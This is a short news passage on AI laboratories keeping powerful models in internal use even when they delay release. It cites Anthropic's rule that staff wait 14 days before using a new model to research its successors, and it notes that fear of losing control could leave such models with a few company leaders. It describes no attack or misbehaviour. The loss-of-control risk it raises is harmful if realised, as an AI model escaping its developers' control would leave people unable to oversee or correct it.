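Delaying a release also does not stop a company from using the model itself. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not remove the risks. It partly recognises this in its new rules, which require staff to wait 14 days before they use a newly trained model to research its successors. If the laboratories decided that their best models were too dangerous to release but kept using them, fear of losing control would leave those models with only the few people who run the companies.
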